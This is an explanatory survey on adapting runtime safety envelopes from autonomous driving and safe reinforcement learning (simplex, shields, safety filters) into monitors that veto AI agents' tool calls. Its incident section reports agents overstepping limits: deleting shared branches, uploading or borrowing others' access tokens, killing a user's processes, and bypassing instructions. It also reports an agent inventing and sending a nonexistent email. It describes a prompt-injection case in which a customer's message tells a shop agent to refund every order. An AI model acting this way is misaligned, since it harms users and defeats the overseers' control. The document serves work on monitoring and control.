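# Runtime Safety Envelopes from Autonomous Driving as Templates for Monitoring AI Agents' Tool Calls

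## Tool-using agents, vetoes and safety envelopes

A safety envelope is the set of states and actions within which a trusted layer of software lets an untrusted controller act freely. Engineers of automated vehicles cannot prove that a large learned controller will always steer and brake correctly, so they build this layer as a small program that watches the controller and overrides it before a collision becomes unavoidable. Because the program is small, they can prove a good deal about it. One form of the idea, the simplex architecture, pairs a capable controller with a simpler, verified one. Another, the shield, comes from research on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and blocks or replaces a learned policy's unsafe actions. A third, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of formulas for the distances a car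 must keep and for its response when a distance becomes too short.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls over many steps. A tool call is a structured request to run a function outside the model, such as a database query, a payment or an email. A monitor is a separate component that inspects each proposed action before it takes effect and can veto it, meaning that the action does not go ahead as proposed. Whether designs from autonomous driving can serve as templates for such monitors depends a good deal on how tool calls work.

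### From request to effect

An online shop might run an operations agent with four tools, which let it query orders, issue refunds, send emails and run database migrations (scripted changes to a database's structure or contents). The shop's developers describe each tool to the model in advance. Under the Model Context Protocol, a vendor-neutral standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's definition includes a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments the tool expects, such as an order number and an amount for the refund tool.

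A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The shop's application passes the message to the model together with the four tool definitions. The model returns a structured request containing the name of the order-query tool and an order number. The application runs the query and sends back the record, and the model then returns a second request, for a refund of 40 euros. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes this exchange as a loop that continues until the model returns something other than a tool request, usually a final answer. The model only returns requests and the application executes them, so a monitor should sit between the refund request and the payment.

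The simplest monitor is a person. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and many applications show a confirmation prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that lets a second model handle approvals in the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Most calls are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but Anthropic also reports that users stop paying close attention over time.

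Software can sit in the same place. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes hooks, which are functions that the developer registers to run at a given moment, such as just before a tool executes. A hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or defer it so that the application can resume it later. It can also rewrite the arguments, for example to redirect a file into an isolated directory. In one example, the hook checks for writes to a file named ".env", where programs often keep passwords and keys. When the agent requests such a write, the hook denies it and gives a reason, and the file is not created. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions. A hook that runs in the background cannot veto a call, because the agent continues without waiting for it to finish.

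An agent normally continues after a tool call is denied. The model receives the reason for the denial as the call's result, and may then make a safer request or reword the denied one.

Some monitors predict the effect of a tool call before deciding whether to allow it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this process. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes a projected state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the policy-relevant part of the environment's current state and Δ describes how calls change it. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor discards the projection, leaves the state at *s* and sends feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a similar method that uses a shadow copy of the monitor's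 world model. The monitor applies the call to the copy, checks the result and rolls it back, so a refused call leaves the real state unchanged.

All of this assumes that the call passes through the monitor. The same work points out that complete enforcement depends on the available tools as well as the rules, because a consequential action that takes another route isn't checked against any rule. Enforcement also depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application usually sees those requests only after the operation has finished, which is too late for a monitor inside the application to stop them.

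### What agents have done without a veto

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents and has published several. One agent deleted branches, which hold separate lines of work on a program, from a shared remote git repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations on a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, saying the model was trying to help and took more initiative than the user intended.

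The deleted branches show how ordinary the steps in such a failure can be. In an example that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a search pattern and issues a delete command. It does each step competently, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A monitor can't detect this misunderstanding from the delete command alone, so it has to compare the command with what the user authorised.

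Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes further cases. An agent that lacked GitHub credentials searched an internal system, found someone else's token and used it. Another treated one of its own processes as broken and shut down every process the user had running on the machine. In tests with deliberately impossible tasks, the model was sometimes asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, and it wrote the email itself from invented details and sent it. When a graphical interface was broken, the model often violated explicit instructions by running scripts or calling exposed APIs, actions that a monitor watching only clicks could not have vetoed.

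These reports are better evidence of what kinds of errors occur than of how often they occur. Anthropic used a model to screen about a tenth of Opus 4.6's actions in its staff's coding sessions, and describes the incidents found as occasional. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a failure rate from ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which a language model simulates the tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, although the simulated users meant no harm and had only left out details. That figure is for older models in a simulated environment.

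They argue for stopping the action beforehand, regardless of the rate, because deleting a record or completing a payment has effects that outlast the conversation, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it. In one case they recount from Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures, an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire table. Errors also accumulate. An unverified assumption at the second step becomes the basis of the fifth, and individually harmless calls can do damage in sequence.

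Overeagerness is one of four causes that Anthropic distinguishes. An agent may also make an honest mistake about what an action affects, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice. The fourth cause is prompt injection, which is text written into the data an agent reads to redirect what the agent does. In the shop, a customer could end a complaint with a line telling the agent to refund every order of the past month. The order query and the customer's message are harmless in themselves, but they bring a stranger's words into the model's input.

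A monitor against any of these can go wrong in two ways. A false block is a veto of an acceptable action, and a miss is the approval of a harmful one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines the corresponding rates for a monitor that has to judge whether an action violates a policy:

- α = P(the monitor flags the action | the action is acceptable)
- β = P(the monitor passes the action | the action is a violation)

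α is a share of the good actions, while β is a share of the harmful ones. Suppose that the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are harmful, and that α is 1% and β is 20%. The monitor then stops about ten of the 990 good refunds and lets two of the ten harmful ones through. Making the same monitor stricter generally lowers β and raises α. A monitor that vetoes everything has a β of zero, but the agent can't issue any refunds.

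### What an envelope requires

Driving engineers pair a detector with a safe fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for machines with learned components as a closed loop of a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. Engineers need three things to build such a loop, and a car with a braking envelope has all three when it approaches a stationary obstacle.

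- A safety predicate is a condition on the state, the history and the proposed action whose truth decides whether the monitor allows the action. For the car, the condition is that the gap to the obstacle stays longer than the distance the car needs to stop.
- A backup controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one would leave the envelope. For the car, it is a routine that applies the brakes firmly and keeps the wheels in the lane.
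- A consequence model is whatever the monitor uses to work out what an action can lead to. For the car, it is the equations of motion, which give a stopping distance of *v*²/2*b* at speed *v* and braking deceleration *b*.

The predicate, the consequence model and the backup depend on one another. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5. The monitor must therefore reject a command that would leave the car at the higher speed with only 50 metres to stop, because the brakes could no longer prevent a collision. The predicate rejects commands that would lead to states where the backup no longer works, and the consequence model identifies those states. In most places, braking to a stop also leaves the car in what the driving literature calls a minimal-risk condition,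 a stable state in which the vehicle can remain when it cannot continue.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the same structure to language-model agents and call it a safety filter. It consists of a fallback policy, a monitor that scores each candidate action, and an intervention scheme that substitutes the fallback when the score is too low. The score estimates how close the system would later come to failure, so the consequence model is part of the monitor. Pandya and colleagues object that existing guardrails for agents typically detect unsafe actions but have no fallback policy. These guardrails can only refuse, and refusing can itself cause harm. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle causes a crash.

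### The shop's agent against the three requirements

An agent's environment differs from a road. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking the changes that agents make to cloud infrastructure, contrasts shields for continuous or reactive controllers with a gate that must catch semantic errors before a single discrete change is made. In that proposal, the gate enforces a fixed procedure, but the judgement about meaning remains probabilistic. This difference matters more for some of the shop's four tools than for others.

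Querying orders is the easy case because the call changes nothing. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) suggests that an application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it as read-only, and ask for confirmation if it is marked "destructive". The refund, the email and the migration all have effects outside the model, and each makes a different requirement the hardest to meet.

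The backup controller is hard to apply to refunds. The safety predicate can be simple. In Ray's example of an assistant for email and payments, one policy caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, which a program can check by keeping a running sum. It is less clear what should happen after the monitor blocks a refund. In Ray's basic model, a blocked call has no external effect and so can never turn a safe history into an unsafe one, but he notes that this leaves out delays, retries and other consequences of the block. For example, a customer who is owed money by Friday may be paid late. If the payment has already gone to the wrong person, the agent has no fallback comparable to braking in a car that would recover the money.

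The safety predicate is hardest to evaluate for the email tool. Software can compare the recipient with an approved list, but checking whether the body discloses personal information or promises a replacement that the shop cannot deliver requires interpreting the text. Ray distinguishes conditions that a program can check exactly, such as a spending cap or a revoked permission, from conditions such as "contains personal information", which need a judge that sometimes errs. The car can measure the length of a gap without such a judge, provided that its sensors work.

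With the migration, the consequence model is the weak point. The same script may be harmless on a test copy and ruinous on the live database, and a command to delete a column does not show which other programs read that column every night. The monitor would need to know what depends on the data, and no short formula exists for that, as one does for stopping distance. Each example is matched here with the component it strains most, but it can strain others too. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email either, and the backup controller can do little about a migration if there is no recent copy of the data.

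Researchers and developers hold three views on what this means for monitoring agents. The first is that people can write explicit rules about tools, arguments and past calls, and a small program can enforce them before each call runs. The second, held by Pandya and colleagues, is that both the monitor and its backup must be learned from the outcomes of agents' actions, because criteria fixed in advance fail in new situations. The third is that it is better to limit the agent's authority from the start, through fewer tools, narrower credentials and lower spending limits, than to veto its actions one at a time.

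## The simplex architecture and its verified backup controller

The simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback-control and radar systems safely while they were running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, explain why factories need it too. They describe a case in which a research department found a better process and showed that it worked in a pilot plant. The production line never adopted it, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the line and cost thousands of dollars, and the technician who wrote the code had left. They wanted new software to be safe to install even if it contained mistakes.

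The standard safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. This catches a broken computer but not an error in the program, because every copy repeats the error. It also hinders upgrades, because a new version is always outvoted if it runs on a minority of the computers and can bring the system down if it runs on the majority and has a bug. Sha and colleagues therefore let redundant components give different outputs, as long as each met the same requirements. They compare this to the oxygen mask on an aircraft, which is inferior to a pressurised cabin but also keeps the passengers alive.

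In their design, a complex new controller runs beside a simple trusted one. The new controller communicates with the rest of the system only through the trusted one, which can therefore lock it out. The trusted controller can also have higher processor priority, so that a runaway program cannot deprive it of computing time. To demonstrate this, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

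Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the simplex design to a standard semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Sha (2001) stated the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and questioned the common belief that diverse software is automatically robust. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, described simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

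Sorting a list is a simple example of the simplex architecture. A fast, unverified routine sorts the list, and a short program checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slower routine that has been proven correct sorts the list again. The error does no harm because the check happens before anyone uses the list. In a car, however, the vehicle has already moved by the time anyone can see that a command was bad, so the monitor has to predict what a command will do.

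### Switching while the backup still works

The simplex literature calls the main, unverified controller the advanced controller and usually calls the backup the baseline controller. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two controllers. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the decision module.

As with the car and the stationary obstacle, the module has to ask whether the backup could still cope from the next state, and not just whether that state is safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the states where it can. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, and let β(*s*) be the action that the backup would take. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

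- *R* contains no unsafe state.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The second condition means that the system stays in the set once the backup takes control. The switching rule is to execute the advanced controller's action *a* if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*, and β(*s*) otherwise.

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the system is in *R* now. If the module accepts *a*, the next state is in *R* because the module checked it, and if the module rejects *a*, the next state is in *R* because of the second condition. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays there, and *R* contains no unsafe state. The argument makes no assumption about how the advanced controller chooses *a*, so it holds for a neural network, a faulty upgrade or a sabotaged controller.

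### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. Its backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and its untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The decision module checks one command every 0.1 seconds. For each one, it adds the distance the car would cover during the cycle to the distance the backup would then need to stop.

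| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 34.3 m | 36.4 m |
| Hold speed | 2.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.0 m | 19.8 m/s | 32.7 m | 34.7 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² (backup) | 2.0 m | 19.4 m/s | 31.4 m | 33.3 m |

If the wall is 35 metres away, the module must reject the first two commands. If it accepted the command to accelerate, the car would have 33.0 metres left but need 34.3 to stop, and it would hit the wall at about 4 metres per second with its brakes fully on. If the backup takes over at 35 metres, the car stops 1.7 metres short.

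Phan and colleagues list several ways to build the check. A module that doesn't inspect individual commands has to allow for the worst possible command and switch as soon as less than 36.4 metres remain. A module that simulates the proposed command for one cycle can wait longer, and at 35 metres it would still let the controller brake gently. If the system's behaviour is uncertain, the module can compute every state the car might reach within the cycle and check that all are recoverable.

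The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind these numbers. Suppose that a brake fault reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The car then needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but a module that still uses 6 in its formula waits until 36.4 metres remain. The car hits the wall at more than 10 metres per second, even though the software has behaved exactly as its designers proved it would. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's dynamics, and that a simplex design made for the healthy system may not work for the faulty one.

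### Checking the backup's plan while the system runs

Proving the backup in advance is often the hardest part. According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, engineers can compute a backup and its switching rule directly when the dynamics and the safety constraints are linear. For nonlinear systems no direct method exists, which has kept simplex from wider use. Mehmood and colleagues drop the advance proof and check each of the backup's plans as the system runs. One cycle works as follows:

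1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan that begins with that command. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for one cycle and then brake to a stop.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if it repeated the last command for ever, the module stores this plan in place of the old one.
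4. The system executes the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. The induction is now over plans instead of states. The module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command is executed. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without endangering the system, provided that the module is correct, its model is accurate, and the system starts with a safe plan.

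A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the advanced controller is always in charge if three conditions hold: every command it issues is recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design in two simulation studies. In the first, twelve robots on a circle had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, all twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In the second, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards each other across a circle, with neural networks derived from an existing collision-avoidance system as the backup. That system was designed for two aircraft. With three,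 the networks on their own let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

In the four-aircraft test, both flights were safe, but the networks on their own interfered more, forcing much larger detours. They kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other. A module that checks the actual plan can let the advanced controller go much closer to the limit.

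In the F-16 study, each aircraft's initial plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever. For a car or a ground robot, the last command can be to stay stopped. The module cannot accept any plan unless the system has some state or routine it can keep up indefinitely.

### Handing control back and retraining

In early simplex designs, the decision module disabled an advanced controller that issued an unrecoverable command, and a person had to re-enable it. The system stayed safe but lost the performance that had justified the advanced controller. The controller also was not retrained to avoid repeating the mistake. Neural Simplex retrains the controller after such commands and returns control to it automatically when it is safe to do so.

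Phan and colleagues give two rules for handing control back to the neural controller. The module can simulate that controller for some time ahead and return control if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary. Their simulated rover uses the second rule. At its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over before the nearest obstacle is less than 0.41 metres away, and the module returns control only when that distance is at least 0.81 metres. The gap between the two distances keeps the rover from switching back and forth.

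While the backup drives, the neural controller keeps proposing actions, and the system simulates their effects without executing them. Proposals that would have been unrecoverable receive a large penalty, and the controller retrains on the results. In 10,000 runs of the rover through a field of obstacles, the backup took over in 456, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so most of the improvement applies to a field the controller had already trained on.

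Phan and colleagues' second study is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose is dangerous, and the controller cannot remove insulin once it has been given, so the backup can only turn the pump off. This works only because the decision module checks, before each dose, whether turning the pump off afterwards would still keep the patient's blood sugar from falling too low. They deliberately undertrained the neural controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs but never did so after retraining.

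They also compared two ways of training a controller to balance an inverted pendulum. The first replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one from the backup and trained the controller on the replacement. The second trained the controller on its own unsafe action and penalized it. All 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action with the first method, and none did with the second. A controller whose errors are corrected without a penalty may stay dependent on the backup.

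### The safety filter as the general form

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, put simplex and many related methods into one scheme with a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The learned filter that Pandya and colleagues built for language-model agents has the same three parts. Simplex intervenes by switching to the backup. Other filters look for the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives a smoother ride. A shield computed from a formal specification also fits the scheme.

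In theory, a perfect filter would intervene only when an action would take the system outside the set of states from which some controller could keep it safe. Engineers could then design the main controller purely for performance, because the filter would keep the system safe without giving up any performance that could be achieved safely. For most robots, nobody can compute such a filter. Hsu and colleagues note that the standard numerical method works for no more than about six continuous state variables. Practical filters therefore use a smaller set, often the states from which one particular fallback works. Neural networks can approximate the full set, but filters built this way have no safety guarantee without a further argument.

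A smaller safe set means more interventions, which can keep a system from doing its task. A robot can avoid causing collisions by never moving, but then it isn't useful. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the exit because they couldn't find a provably safe gap to merge into.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute part of this caution to how the filters test for safety. The filters check whether the backup would succeed, even though the main controller might be safe if left alone. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane and the next lane is free. The learned controller is about to change lanes, but the car is already too close to the lorry to stop behind it. Model predictive shielding, one of the methods they compare, checks only what happens if the backup takes over after the next cycle. If the backup can only brake, the method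 overrides the lane change.

Another method, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. It can let the main controller continue if it finds a plan in which the car completes the lane change and then brakes. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the main controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. Gatekeeper has to predict what the main controller will do until the switch, whereas classic simplex needs only the controller's next command.

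## Shields in safe reinforcement learning

The designer of a shield writes a specification and a finite model of the environment, and a program computes the shield from them. A simplex designer has to write a backup controller and prove that it works. A shield also restricts the main controller less, because it accepts any action that leaves at least one safe way to continue. Simplex accepts an action only if one particular backup controller could keep the system safe afterwards.

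Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A learner can do damage while it trains, and nothing guarantees that it will behave safely afterwards. Their shield protects the system during and after training, and its guarantee does not depend on what the learner has learned.

### From a specification to a shield

The designer writes the safety specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires a tank's level to stay below 100 forever. Formulas can also constrain duration and sequence, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for three seconds or an agent to query an order before refunding it. Any violation of a safety specification happens after a finite number of steps, and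 no later step can undo it.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a finite description of how the environment can respond to each action. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do. A program then builds the shield:

1. It translates the specification into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the observation and the action at each step and enters an error state when they violate the specification.
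2. It combines this automaton with the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the specification automaton ever enters its error state.
3. It computes the winning region *W*, the set of game states from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
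4. In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in *W*.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard procedure for the third step. The program starts with all the safe states and discards every state in which no action is certain to keep the system among the remaining ones. Each discarded state can make others untenable, so the program repeats this until nothing changes:

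*S*ᵢ₊₁ = {*s* in *S*ᵢ : some action has all its possible outcomes in *S*ᵢ}

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could later force a violation, whatever the learner did next. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the round counts as a win for the system in the game, and the correctness guarantee no longer holds.

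### The water tank

The paper's running example is a controller that opens and closes the valve filling a 100-litre hot-water tank. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way not known in advance, so the learner has to discover an energy-efficient pattern. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

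To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula applies when the valve opens. Combining the specification with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states. The worst-case levels show that the resulting shield never lets the valve open when the level is above 93 litres or close when it is below 4 litres.

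| Action | Now | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 93 litres | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| Open at 94 litres | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 (overflow) |
| Close at 4 litres | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Close at 3 litres | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (dry) |

A controller that opens the valve at 94 litres has broken no rule a second later, when the tank holds at most 96 litres. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, which could bring the level to 100, and closing it early would break the wear rule. The controller therefore has no option that is certain to be safe. The tank might not overflow if someone is running a hot tap, but the shield must allow for zero outflow because the abstraction permits it.

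The program finds the limit by working backwards. It discards the state with 98 litres and one more compulsory second of filling, because 2 litres could arrive in that second. It then discards the state with 96 litres and two compulsory seconds, which can lead to the 98-litre state. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to the 96-litre state, so the shield blocks that action. The state with 94 litres and a closed valve remains in the winning region, because the valve can stay closed.

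### Offering safe actions or correcting a choice

At each step, a preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In effect, the learner faces a new problem in which the unsafe actions do not exist, so the usual proofs that learning converges still apply.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the learner chooses it, passing safe actions on unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. This works even with an already trained policy that has no information about the shield. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. A monitor that vetoes tool calls also acts after the agent chooses, but a post-posed shield always has a safe replacement available because every state in the winning region has at least one safe action.

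When a shield replaces a learner's action during training, the designer can either penalize the learner for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the learner gets the replacement's reward, it may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since it isn't penalized for them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalties do not guarantee a safe final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

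### Four simulated tests

The shields were tested on a robot in a grid, a car, an Atari game and the water tank. The robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of the two grids it was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps. Building these shields took 2 seconds or less. Only learners without a shield received negative rewards for violations. In the grid with the opponent, the only learner that found the best path had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and received no penalties when the shield corrected it.

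The car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster, while the one without was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting the score. In the water tank, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

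These tests favored the shield because its abstractions of the two grids were exact, and in *Seaquest* it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable whenever the set of safe actions depends on the state.

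### Allowing a small risk

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely that violation is. In highly random environments, this can rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

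For each action *a*, such a shield computes *p*(*a*), the lowest probability of a violation that the learner could still achieve after taking *a*. It allows *a* if δ · *p*(*a*) ≤ *p*\*, where *p*\* is the value for the safest available action. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the learner always has at least one allowed action.

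*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not limit the total risk. In one of its examples, a system faces an unavoidable 10% chance of failure at its last step, and each of two earlier decisions offers a risky option that carries its own 10% chance of failure. At either decision, the risky option leads to failure with probability 19% if the learner chooses safely afterwards, compared with 10% for the safe option. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky option at both decisions. A learner that takes it both times fails 27.1% of the time, even if the designer wanted at most 20%.

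Their main result is that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both keep every learner within the limit and avoid interfering with learners that already meet it. Their proof uses a model that works like a coin toss. Suppose the limit is 50%, and after either heads or tails the learner can choose a safe action or one that certainly ends in failure. A learner that chooses failure after only one of the two outcomes fails half the time, which is acceptable. A learner that chooses it after both always fails. When the coin lands heads, the shield has no information about what the learner would have done after tails. Blocking the risky action would therefore interfere with the learner that chooses it only after heads, and the same problem arises after tails. But if the shield allows the action after both outcomes, the learner that always chooses it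 always fails.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for the paths that the learner did not take, so it is safe but blocks a lot. An optimistic shield is based on the best case and gives only a weak safety guarantee. A saturated shield fixes in advance how much risk each path may carry, for example by allowing the risky action only after heads. It is safe and cannot be changed to allow more learners without becoming unsafe, but it still blocks some safe learners.

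They also build shields step by step from recorded behaviour, adding a choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. In a battery-management task with a 1% limit, one existing type of probabilistic shield allowed every action, and the probability of failure was 47.9%. A shield built from records kept that probability at 1.0% and allowed 79% of actions, while the classical shield allowed 77%. In a larger drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, the new shield allowed 74% of one learner's actions and the classical shield allowed 16%. All these results assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly.

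### Checking only the near future

Computing a shield in advance means analysing every combination of state and action, many of which the system will never meet. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes the risks while the system runs. For example, a robot moving along a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield uses that time to analyse the options there, taking into account everything other robots might do before it arrives.

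Könighofer and colleagues tested their online method on a two-player version of Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. In a similar setting with a horizon of 10 steps, earlier researchers had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance. They name three drawbacks of the online method. The analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so the system must be able to wait. The computation grows exponentially with the horizon. The method also can't detect violations beyond the horizon, so the learner may enter a position where every option is dangerous.

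The Snake experiments confirm that a learner can come to depend on its shield. When playing without a shield, a learner that had trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while the same kind of learner trained with a shield won only 698. When playing with a shield, they won 913 and 906 respectively. Phan and colleagues had largely removed this dependence in Neural Simplex by penalizing unsafe proposals, but in Snake, penalties raised the 698 wins to 776 at best. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties may be hard for the learner to interpret because they apply to actions that could lead to a collision several steps later.

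Model predictive shielding, the method that overrode the lane change behind the stopped lorry, does not compute a winning region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies the simplex switching rule, using simulation to check whether the backup could still reach a set of states from which it stays safe forever. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) splits the backup into one policy that brings the system to an equilibrium, such as a robot at rest, and another that keeps it there.

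This method handles continuous motion and its guarantee has no time limit, but the designer again has to supply a backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the model of the motion from data, so it can guarantee only that the backup will succeed with high probability.

### When the shield sees too little or too late

A shield also has to know the current state. If the gauge on the water tank can be wrong by 2 litres, the shield must refuse to open the valve at any reading above 91, because the true level might be above 93. In the general case, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) addresses, the system has to estimate from its history how probable each state is. Each set of these probabilities becomes one state of a new model, which then has infinitely many states. For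 such systems, *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) computes winning regions that do not depend on the exact transition probabilities. It finds a large region rather than the largest, so the shield may block some safe actions.

Delay has a similar effect. For a car at 20 metres per second, a distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 2 metres. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) assumes the worst possible delay in the safety game, so the system must stay safe without knowing exactly where it is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tests in the driving simulator Carla of how well such shields prevent collisions with pedestrians and between cars at intersections.

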